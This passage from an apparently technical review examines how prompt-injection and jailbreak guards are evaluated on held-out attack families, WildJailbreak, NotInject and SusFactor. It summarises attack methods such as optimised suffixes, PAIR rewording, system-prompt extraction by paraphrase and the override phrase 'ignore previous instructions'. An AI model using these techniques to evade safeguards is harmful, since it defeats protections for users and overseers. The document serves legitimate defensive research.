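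Every version of the defence still answered at least 97% of ordinary prompts on average, compared with 99% for the original models. Conventional fine-tuning on the same mixture of 30 examples rejected a similar share of attacks (96.14%) but answered only 24.64% of ordinary prompts.

### What the plain-only result supports

The pretraining hypothesis predicts this result. The defence is also unlikely to have learned a new concept of harm from fifteen examples and with a limited ability to adjust existing signals. It seems more likely that the models already represented the harm in most of these prompts and that training made them act on it.

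However, the models may have learned both the concept and the habit of refusing after pretraining. All five are chat models, and their original versions already refused between 69% and nearly 100% of plain harmful requests.

Most of the disguises also leave the request fairly easy to recognise. A GCG attack typically adds a string to the request without changing its wording, so a defence that responds to familiar harmful wording could still do well. None of the nine types uses ciphers or translation. PAIR is a harder test because it can reword the request, but the plain version did well on it too.

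Another possible explanation applies mainly to the token strings. An automated search tunes them to the exact internal workings of one model, so changing a fifth of the heads might break them even if the defence recognised nothing. Obidov and colleagues therefore ran GCG and PAIR again, this time directly against models defended by the plain version. Average rejection fell from 95.6% to 88.9% for GCG and from 93.8% to 81.5% for PAIR, so the share of PAIR attacks that got through roughly tripled. Both rejection rates are still well above those of the original models, so this explanation does not account for most of the improvement.

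A small separate guard might not benefit as much from plain training. AttentionSwitch uses the chatbot's own reading of the prompt, and a chatbot has to understand a disguised request to answer it. A guard with far fewer parameters may not understand it at all. AttentionSwitch also strengthens refusals that the chatbot already gives, and a guard built on a base model has none to strengthen. Llama Guard, for instance, missed most of Yang and colleagues' harmful requests when they were placed inside program code.

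The scores are not directly comparable either. The original chatbots rejected 71.2% of the attacks on their own, and AttentionSwitch's 96.44% includes those rejections. The plain version stopped about 88% of the attacks that had succeeded against the original chatbots, which is a better figure to compare with a guard's recall.

### Four attack families with the same goal

The plain version of AttentionSwitch was trained only on undisguised requests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* instead leaves one attack family out of training at a time, and reports almost perfect results. Its system, AdvGuard, is designed to stop people from extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions, an attack that often takes many queries.

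AdvGuard first scores each query with a small text classifier. It then links the query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same question creates a large cluster of linked queries. Once a cluster contains 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high. If so, a neural network classifies the cluster as an attack or as harmless, using only the similarity scores and the pattern of links.

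The leave-one-family-out test used four published attack methods. One repeatedly paraphrases its queries, PLeak optimises them, LeakAgent trains a model to write them, and PromptFuzz mutates existing ones. The researchers trained the network on three methods and tested it on about 2,000 clusters, half of them attacks by the fourth method. Recall was 99.9% when they left out PLeak and 100% when they left out any of the others, a mean of 99.98%, with no false positives.

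These methods write very different queries, but they share one goal and tend to pursue it by sending many similar queries. The network can detect only similarity between queries, so a new method may look almost the same to it as the old ones. A guard that reads text faces much larger differences, so whether two families are really different depends on what the guard reads. In the same paper, Meta's Prompt Guard flagged about 96% of the paraphrased queries, 57% of PLeak's and 35% of LeakAgent's.

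AdvGuard's first-stage text classifier is the part most like a guard classifier. Used alone on multi-turn conversations, it caught 69% of attacks. The paper gives no leave-one-family-out results for this stage, so the 99.98% is not evidence that a guard can recognise an extraction attempt worded in a new way.

The held-out test also seems to have been easier than the main one. In the main test, where no family was deliberately left out, the full system's recall on mixed streams of queries ranged from 91.1% to 100%, and it flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries. Leaving out a family is unlikely to have improved the system, so the better held-out results more likely came from using ready-made clusters, while the main test required the system to find attacks among other traffic.

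Having equal numbers of attacks and harmless clusters also inflates the F1 score, which averaged 99.99% in the held-out test. In one stream where a tenth of the queries were attacks, AdvGuard had a recall of 98.0%, a false-positive rate of 3.4% and an F1 of 85.7%. The same recall and false-positive rate on a balanced test set would give an F1 of about 97%.

Detecting repetition is still a reasonable defence, because avoiding it makes an attacker's search take more effort. But someone who needs only a few queries, or who spreads them over several accounts, would leave no large cluster. An attack of that kind would be a much stronger test of the network's generalization than a different automated search.

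### A high AUC with almost no recall

Even when the families differ, the choice of measure can hide a failure. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a chat model's activations or gradients on twelve jailbreak families. Two of them, a linear probe and MTK, learn from the same 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. The harmful prompts come from collections of mostly plain requests, so all twelve families are effectively held out.

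The probe's results are far less encouraging than AttentionSwitch's. Its mean AUC over the twelve families was between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on the chat model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, its mean recall was 40% to 71%. At 1%, it was 19% to 42%. Good results from training a defence inside the chatbot on undisguised requests alone therefore do not guarantee good results for a simple detector that reads the chatbot's activations. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different attacks and the probe gets no credit for requests that the chatbot would refuse anyway.

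Results for individual families varied even more. The table shows some of MTK's scores at the 5% cap.

| Attack family | Llama-2: AUC | Recall | Llama-3: AUC | Recall | Mistral: AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template with an optimised suffix) | 0.942 | 11.4% | 0.918 | 0.2% | 0.981 | 100.0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% | 0.975 | 75.2% | 0.958 | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 | 93.6% | 0.984 | 95.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
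| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 0.922 | 58.4% | 0.960 | 86.2% | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| PAIR | 0.936 | 76.8% | 0.956 | 82.8% | 0.977 | 90.6% |
| Mean of all twelve families | 0.935 | 57.0% | 0.962 | 74.2% | 0.943 | 60.8% |

On Llama-3, a random SAA prompt outranks a random harmless one almost 92% of the time, yet MTK catches only one SAA prompt in 500. This is possible because AUC is the average recall over every possible false-positive rate α, from 0 to 1:

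AUC = ∫₀¹ R(α) dα

Suppose every prompt in an attack family gets the same score, and a share q of harmless prompts score higher. Recall is zero at any false-positive rate below q and 100% above it, so the AUC is 1 − q. If q is 6%, the AUC is 0.94, but a guard limited to a 5% false-positive rate misses the whole family.

SAA on Llama-2 comes close to this case. MTK's recall rises from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate increases from 5.4% to 7.6%. Reflex-Guard's recall on structured prompts was just as sensitive to a small change in threshold.

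The SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request, which may be why their scores are so similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore applied SAA's template and suffixes to 850 different requests. Recall hardly changed, at 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Removing the suffixes from the same requests raised recall to 93.5% and 96.9%, so MTK could evidently detect these harmful requests when the suffixes did not hide them.

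### Thresholds and training prompts

The source of the harmless prompts used to set the threshold can matter as much as the cap on the false-positive rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on Dolly, a collection of tidy written instructions, the probe's mean recall on Llama-2 was 95.4%, but it flagged 19.8% of harmless ToxicChat prompts instead of the intended 5%. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, recall was 70.5%. A researcher could truthfully report either figure as recall at a nominal 5% false-positive rate, but only the second describes a guard that stays within that limit on real traffic.

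The choice of held-out family can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, regardless of whether the text is harmful. With Llama-3 and a 5% cap, the filter caught every SAA prompt and the probe caught none. But averaged over all twelve families, the probe caught 68.3% and the filter 23.3%.

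Another experiment comes close to testing augmentation directly. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts in SAA's style, none of them from the test set. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but mean recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall fell from 43.8% to 32.4% on SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% on the other families. Using ordinary harmful prompts as the replacements lowered Mistral's recall on the other families only to 41.7%.

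This counts against the idea that adding any disguise teaches a detector to look past disguises. But the augmentation hypothesis involves many kinds of disguise, and the experiment added only one. MTK also compares new prompts with stored examples, so a fine-tuned guard might respond differently.

Mistral's starting figure of 43.8% is much lower than the 100% in the table because the results depend on the random draw of reference prompts. Over 50 random seeds, MTK's recall on SAA with Mistral ranged from zero to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The table's 100% comes from the single seed in MTK's published configuration. With a detector this unstable, a single test on a held-out family could give almost any result.

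Tehabsim and colleagues used published prompts and did not check that each one could still elicit a harmful answer, so some of the misses may have been harmless in practice.

### The same guard under two attack methods

A fixed set of prompts is also a weak test of what an attacker could find by searching. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven defences, mainly around the chat model Vicuna, with two attack methods that adapt to each defence. One defence was an 8-billion-parameter guard that reads both the prompt and the answer.

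The first attack combines sentences from a pool of 30 and puts them in front of one of 100 harmful requests. Over 30 rounds, it keeps and recombines the versions most likely to make the chatbot comply. Its success rate was 0.74 with no defence and 0.03 with the guard. In the second attack, a model rewrites its own prompts. This attack had one-thirtieth of the first attack's search budget, yet its success rate against the guard was 0.19.

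Equal budgets would probably have increased the difference, since more attempts should help the second attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that this attack succeeds far less often overall than the first. The guard must therefore have stopped a much smaller share of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

A likely reason is that the first attack can only add sentences and leaves the request unchanged. The guard blocked 98% of the plain requests and 96% of the prompts from the first attack, so the extra sentences made almost no difference. A model that rewrites the whole prompt can remove the wording the guard relies on. It can also change what the prompt asks for, as participants did in Anthropic's bounty, so some of the 0.19 may not be failures to recognise the original harm.

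Grading errors are unlikely to explain the whole 16-point difference between the two attacks. When the automated grader judged the same response twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. Using a human annotator's labels where they were available raised the first attack's success rate by at most 6 points for any defence.

The effectiveness of other defences varied even more between attacks. A filter that blocks improbable text stopped every prompt with a fixed optimised suffix but none from the sentence-combining attack. A probe with an AUC of 0.93 for separating harmful from harmless prompts blocked 89% of plain requests but none from the sentence-combining attack, which had searched for versions that the probe scored as harmless.

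### What a leave-one-family-out test should report

An evaluation of a guard should report at least its recall on each held-out family, not just the average, at a single threshold chosen without any held-out data. It should also report the false-positive rate on real traffic from a source not used to set the threshold. AUC is a useful addition because it can show whether the guard separates a family's attacks poorly from benign requests, or separates them well but scores them just below the threshold.

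The test needs attack families that differ in the information the guard receives. For a guard that reads text, the families should hide the request in different ways, preferably with a measure of how closely each one resembles the most similar family in training. Every family should contain the same harmful requests, and there should be many of them, because hundreds of prompts built on one request can all pass or fail together.

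Researchers should repeat the training with different random seeds and samples of training data and report the range of results. If an attack involves a search, they should state the search budget, which system it was run against and how often the attack succeeds with no guard. They should report results for a fixed collection of old attacks and a fresh search against the guard in separate columns, because the two tests measure different things.

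Every test should also include a matching guard trained only on undisguised requests. If that guard does as well on the held-out families as the augmented one, the augmentation did not cause the generalization, even if both have high recall.

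## Harmless requests in the same disguises

Researchers can test whether an augmented guard responds to the harm or to the disguise by putting harmless requests in the same disguises and counting how many the guard flags. A comparison with a guard trained only on undisguised requests can show whether augmentation improved recall, but not which of the two the augmented guard responds to.

### The two-by-two test

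The test uses harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form. In these invented results, guard A has learned to flag suspicious words and odd formats, and guard B has learned to recognise harm.

| Requests | Guard A flags | Guard B flags |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 96% | 95% |
| Plain, harmless | 1% | 2% |
| Disguised, harmful | 97% | 90% |
| Disguised, harmless | 93% | 5% |

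Many evaluations measure recall on disguised harmful requests and false positives on plain harmless ones, and leave out the other two groups. Guard A would win such an evaluation on both counts, even though it can hardly tell harmful from harmless once a request is disguised. For a disguise F, the useful quantity is the difference

D(F) = P(flag | harmful, F) − P(flag | harmless, F)

which is 4 points for guard A and 85 for guard B. It is zero for a guard that blocks all coded text, however high its recall.

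The test also needs the plain harmful requests, to check whether a guard that misses a disguised request would have caught the plain version. The harmless requests should cover similar subjects to the harmful ones, since otherwise a guard could pass by recognising the subject.

### WildJailbreak and its four kinds of request

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which it describes as the first safety training resource to cover all four groups. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests and 50,050 plain harmless ones that resemble them in keywords or subject.

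The disguises came from about 16,850 real user prompts in public chat logs, each of which had drawn a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained chatbot. GPT-4 listed the tactics in each prompt, and after grouping duplicates, the researchers had about 5,700 distinct ones, such as opening with a content warning or treating the harm as a joke. Language models then rewrote the plain requests using random combinations of these tactics, producing 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 disguised harmless ones. One harmless request asks why left-handed people might face discrimination, but it refers to them in code words and tells the chatbot to disregard its earlier protocols.

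To find out what each group contributes, the researchers trained chatbots on different parts of the data. Like guards, these chatbots had to decide which requests to reject. Each started from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 and also trained on 300,000 general examples. The last column covers human-written jailbreaks from a different collection, Do-Anything-Now.

| Safety data added | Disguised harmful: attack success | Disguised harmless: refused | Plain harmless: refused | Other jailbreaks: attack success |
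|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% | 66.0% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 43.7% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% | 44.3% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% | 16.0% |
| Plain and disguised, harmful only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| All four groups | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 14.0% |

Chatbots trained on disguised harmful requests but no harmless ones refused more than half of the disguised harmless requests. A test on undisguised harmless requests would have missed this almost entirely, because refusal rates on XSTest, a set of undisguised harmless questions with alarming words, stayed between 6% and 10% whatever the training data.

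The harmless examples also seem to have helped against attacks. Adding disguised harmless requests to the disguised harmful ones in the training set cut the success rate of the Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0%, as the augmentation hypothesis would predict. Anthropic's classifiers likewise became less robust without their synthetic harmless data. However, the larger training set may explain part of the gain. The gain also did not appear on a second outside collection, made up of simple jailbreak templates, where the two chatbots refused 80.5% and 80.0% of prompts.

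Training on plain requests alone had much less effect in the WildJailbreak experiments than in the AttentionSwitch experiments, probably because the Llama 2 base model had no existing refusal behavior to build on. A guard built on a base model also lacks this behavior, so the WildJailbreak result is the more relevant of the two. However, WildJailbreak's disguised test prompts used the same tactics as its disguised training prompts.

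### ARBITER's results on WildJailbreak

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, tested ARBITER, a guard fine-tuned from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which contains only disguised requests. Before giving a verdict, ARBITER writes a short argument that the prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. Islam and colleagues trained it on a different dataset, WildGuardMix, and compared its results with published results for another guard, AprielGuard. The last row below shows calculated results for a guard that flags every prompt.

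| Guard | Recall | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 96.15% | 3.85% | 7.62% | 99.17% | 97.64% |
| AprielGuard | 96% | 4% | 31% | 97% | 96% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90.5% | 95.0% |

ARBITER and AprielGuard caught the same share of harmful requests, but AprielGuard flagged four times as many of the harmless ones. Their F1 scores barely differ because the evaluation set has nearly ten harmful prompts for each harmless one. A guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score within about a point of AprielGuard's.

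The false-positive rate is estimated from few prompts. ARBITER's percentages are consistent with 16 of 210 harmless prompts being flagged (*WildTeaming at Scale* mentions slightly more prompts, 250), so the true rate could be about 5% to 12%. Still, D(F) is about 89 points for ARBITER and 65 for AprielGuard, which is strong evidence that ARBITER does not flag prompts just for using these disguises.

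The undisguised prompts, both harmful and harmless, come from XSTest. ARBITER flagged 97.0% of the harmful ones and 4.8% of the harmless ones, so the disguises made little difference to either rate. This comparison is only approximate because the undisguised and disguised prompts contain different requests.

The disguises in the WildJailbreak test were probably not new, although Islam and colleagues call the test out-of-domain. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share several creators, and Silverstein, Golub and colleagues write in *SusFactor* that the prompts in WildGuardMix's test split come from the same distribution as WildJailbreak. The result is therefore better evidence about new requests in known disguises than about new attack families.

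It is also unclear how much the written arguments contribute, because the paper gives no WildJailbreak score for a version without them. A version trained on WildGuardMix with a standard method to give only its final answer had an F1 three points above ARBITER's on one of three ordinary benchmarks and slightly below it on the other two. The training data may be the main reason for the low false-positive rate. Writing the arguments also slows the guard from 0.07 to 0.66 seconds per prompt.

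### Harmless prompts with attack-like words

A guard can overreact to a single word as well as to a whole disguise. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies this in guards against prompt injection. Many injections tell a model to "ignore previous instructions", so a guard may learn to treat "ignore" as a sign of attack and block someone who asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code.

To find such trigger words, they ranked words by frequency in a harmless collection and in a collection of attacks, and compared the ranks:

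Δr(w) = R_harmless(w) − R_attack(w)

A large value means that the word w is much more common in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and the resulting test set, NotInject, has 339 sentences. The table shows the share of prompts that each of several guards flagged.

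| Guard | Attacks | NotInject | Other harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 97.1% | 99.1% | 73.2% |
| Deepset | 91.5% | 94.7% | 65.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 43.4% | 13.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a guard | 79.1% | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

ProtectAI v2 gives the clearest evidence of trigger-word bias. It flagged NotInject sentences about three times as often as other harmless prompts, and the share of NotInject sentences it flagged rose from 24% with one trigger word to 54% with three. Prompt Guard and Deepset flagged most harmless prompts with or without trigger words, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. Llama Guard 3 flagged few NotInject sentences, but it rarely flags anything and missed most of the attacks, so this result doesn't show that it can tell harmless prompts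 from attacks.

### Retraining against trigger words

Li and Liu first trained their own guard, InjecGuard, on public datasets. Some formats were rare among the attacks in that data, so they then added 435 synthetic attacks in 17 formats, such as emails, web pages and Base64, but no harmless examples in those formats.

Li and Liu next fed the guard every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing those tokens, then added the sentences to the training data and retrained the guard from scratch.

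| Training data | Attacks flagged | NotInject flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 70.2% | 24.8% |
| Plus 435 synthetic attacks | 76.0% | 35.7% |
| Plus 500 harmless sentences as well | 80.6% | 25.4% |
| Plus 1,000 instead of 500 | 77.4% | 12.7% |
| Plus 2,000 instead of 500 | 71.1% | 7.4% |

The synthetic attacks made up less than 1% of the training data, but they raised recall by 6 points and false positives on NotInject by 11. They probably repeated common attack phrases, which would have strengthened the link between those phrases and the attack label. Adding the first 500 harmless sentences undid the increase in false positives and improved recall. After that, each further reduction in false positives lowered recall, a tradeoff that a developer could also make by raising the threshold.

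Retraining probably helps less than the fall from 35.7% to 12.7% suggests. Li and Liu used the same model and instructions to write both the retraining sentences and NotInject, so the guard may have learned to recognise that style of sentence as harmless. They also chose 1,000 sentences because that number gave the best average on the test sets. Retraining lowered the share of harmless near misses flagged in an independent benchmark from 12.1% to 8.9%, a smaller but more convincing gain. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the work that uses the guard's new name, reports nearly the same headline result.

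*PIDS-Bench* (2026) later found a similar bias in a simple injection detector that adds up a weight for each word. Besides very common words, its strongest signs of attack included "disregard", "instructions", "hidden" and "system". It gave an attack probability of 0.85 to a harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Two fine-tuned language models in the same study also flagged too many harmless prompts, but the cause is less certain because their weights can't be read in this way.

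Guards trained to detect harm do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while the rate for IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. The paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged no sentences. These low rates are not very surprising, because the trigger words are typical of injections and a harm detector is unlikely to associate them with its own categories. However, the increase for Qwen3Guard and Granite suggests that some of the bias remains.

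### Technique detectors and harm detectors

Whether a guard should flag a disguised harmless request depends on what the guard is for. A harm detector should let through the question about left-handed people. A technique detector, built to spot attempts to manipulate a chatbot, could reasonably flag it because it tells the chatbot to disregard its protocols. But a technique detector may miss a harmful request that uses no obvious technique.

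Silverstein and colleagues compared both kinds of guard with SusFactor, a 560-million-parameter model meant to detect malicious intent in general. SusFactor is a product of their own company, 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for attacks on AI models. The comparison used WildGuardTest, the test split of WildGuardMix. Of its 1,699 prompts, 455 are harmless but disguised.

| Guard | Aimed at | AUC | Recall | Disguised harmless flagged | Plain harmless flagged |
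|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Harm | 0.898 | 85.0% | 8.6% | 2.4% |
| SusFactor | Malicious intent | 0.878 | 74.4% | 24.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Harm | 0.807 | 65.1% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Technique | 0.657 | 27.6% | 18.9% | 1.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Technique | 0.549 | 31.2% | 50.6% | 0.4% |

The technique detectors had the lowest AUCs, and ProtectAI v2 was close to chance. It flagged half of the disguised harmless prompts and almost none of the plain ones, much like guard A in the invented example, but it also missed most of the harmful prompts. The paper's recall figures combine plain and disguised requests, so we can't tell how many disguised harmful prompts ProtectAI v2 caught. Part of the low recall comes from the same mismatch of purpose as in Fomin's comparison.

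JailbreakBench results don't have that problem because every attack in the benchmark is a jailbreak. 0DIN reports that Prompt Guard 2 missed only 2.1% of attacks by DSN, a method that adds an optimised string to a plainly worded request. It missed 79.7% of PAIR's attacks, one of which presents the request as a history professor's research for a book. Prompt Guard 2 was evidently much better at detecting strange strings than harmful requests in natural language.

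Its overall AUC on JailbreakBench was nevertheless 0.946. Judging from the published rates, only 69 of the 338 attacks came from PAIR, and the rest contained optimised strings. All 100 harmless prompts were plain, so a guard could flag any strange text as an attack without causing false positives.

The comparison on WildGuardTest also favors SusFactor. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 give only a yes or no, and their AUCs in the table equal the average of their recall and the share of harmless prompts they let through. Calculated the same way, SusFactor's AUC would be 0.811 instead of 0.878, well below WildGuard and level with Llama Guard 3. WildGuard also had an advantage, because its developers trained it on data from the same collection.

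SusFactor flagged 24.2% of disguised harmless prompts on WildGuardTest and 1.0% of plain ones, so the disguise clearly affected its verdicts. 0DIN infers that SusFactor detects intent rather than surface technique because it missed about 12% of attacks from each method on JailbreakBench, but the WildGuardTest result counts against this. SusFactor's training data included 25,000 disguised harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, so training on harmless examples in familiar disguises doesn't guarantee that a guard will learn to ignore the disguise, at least if the guard is a small model.

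SusFactor's training data also included 3,426 attacks from the bug bounty, some with optimised strings. When Silverstein and colleagues left these attacks out, the share of JailbreakBench attacks that SusFactor missed rose from 12.1% to 77.5%. For GCG attacks, the share rose from 12.5% to 86.3%, although GCG leaves the wording of the harmful request intact. For PAIR attacks, whose style is closer to WildJailbreak's, it rose only from 11.6% to 31.9%.

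They conclude that the bounty provides a signal that synthetic data cannot. However, they did not try replacing the bounty attacks with synthetic ones, and a program can generate optimised strings. They also trained each version only once. All the bounty attacks were labelled malicious, and JailbreakBench has no harmless requests with optimised strings attached, so SusFactor may have learned either to ignore the strings or to flag any request that contains one.
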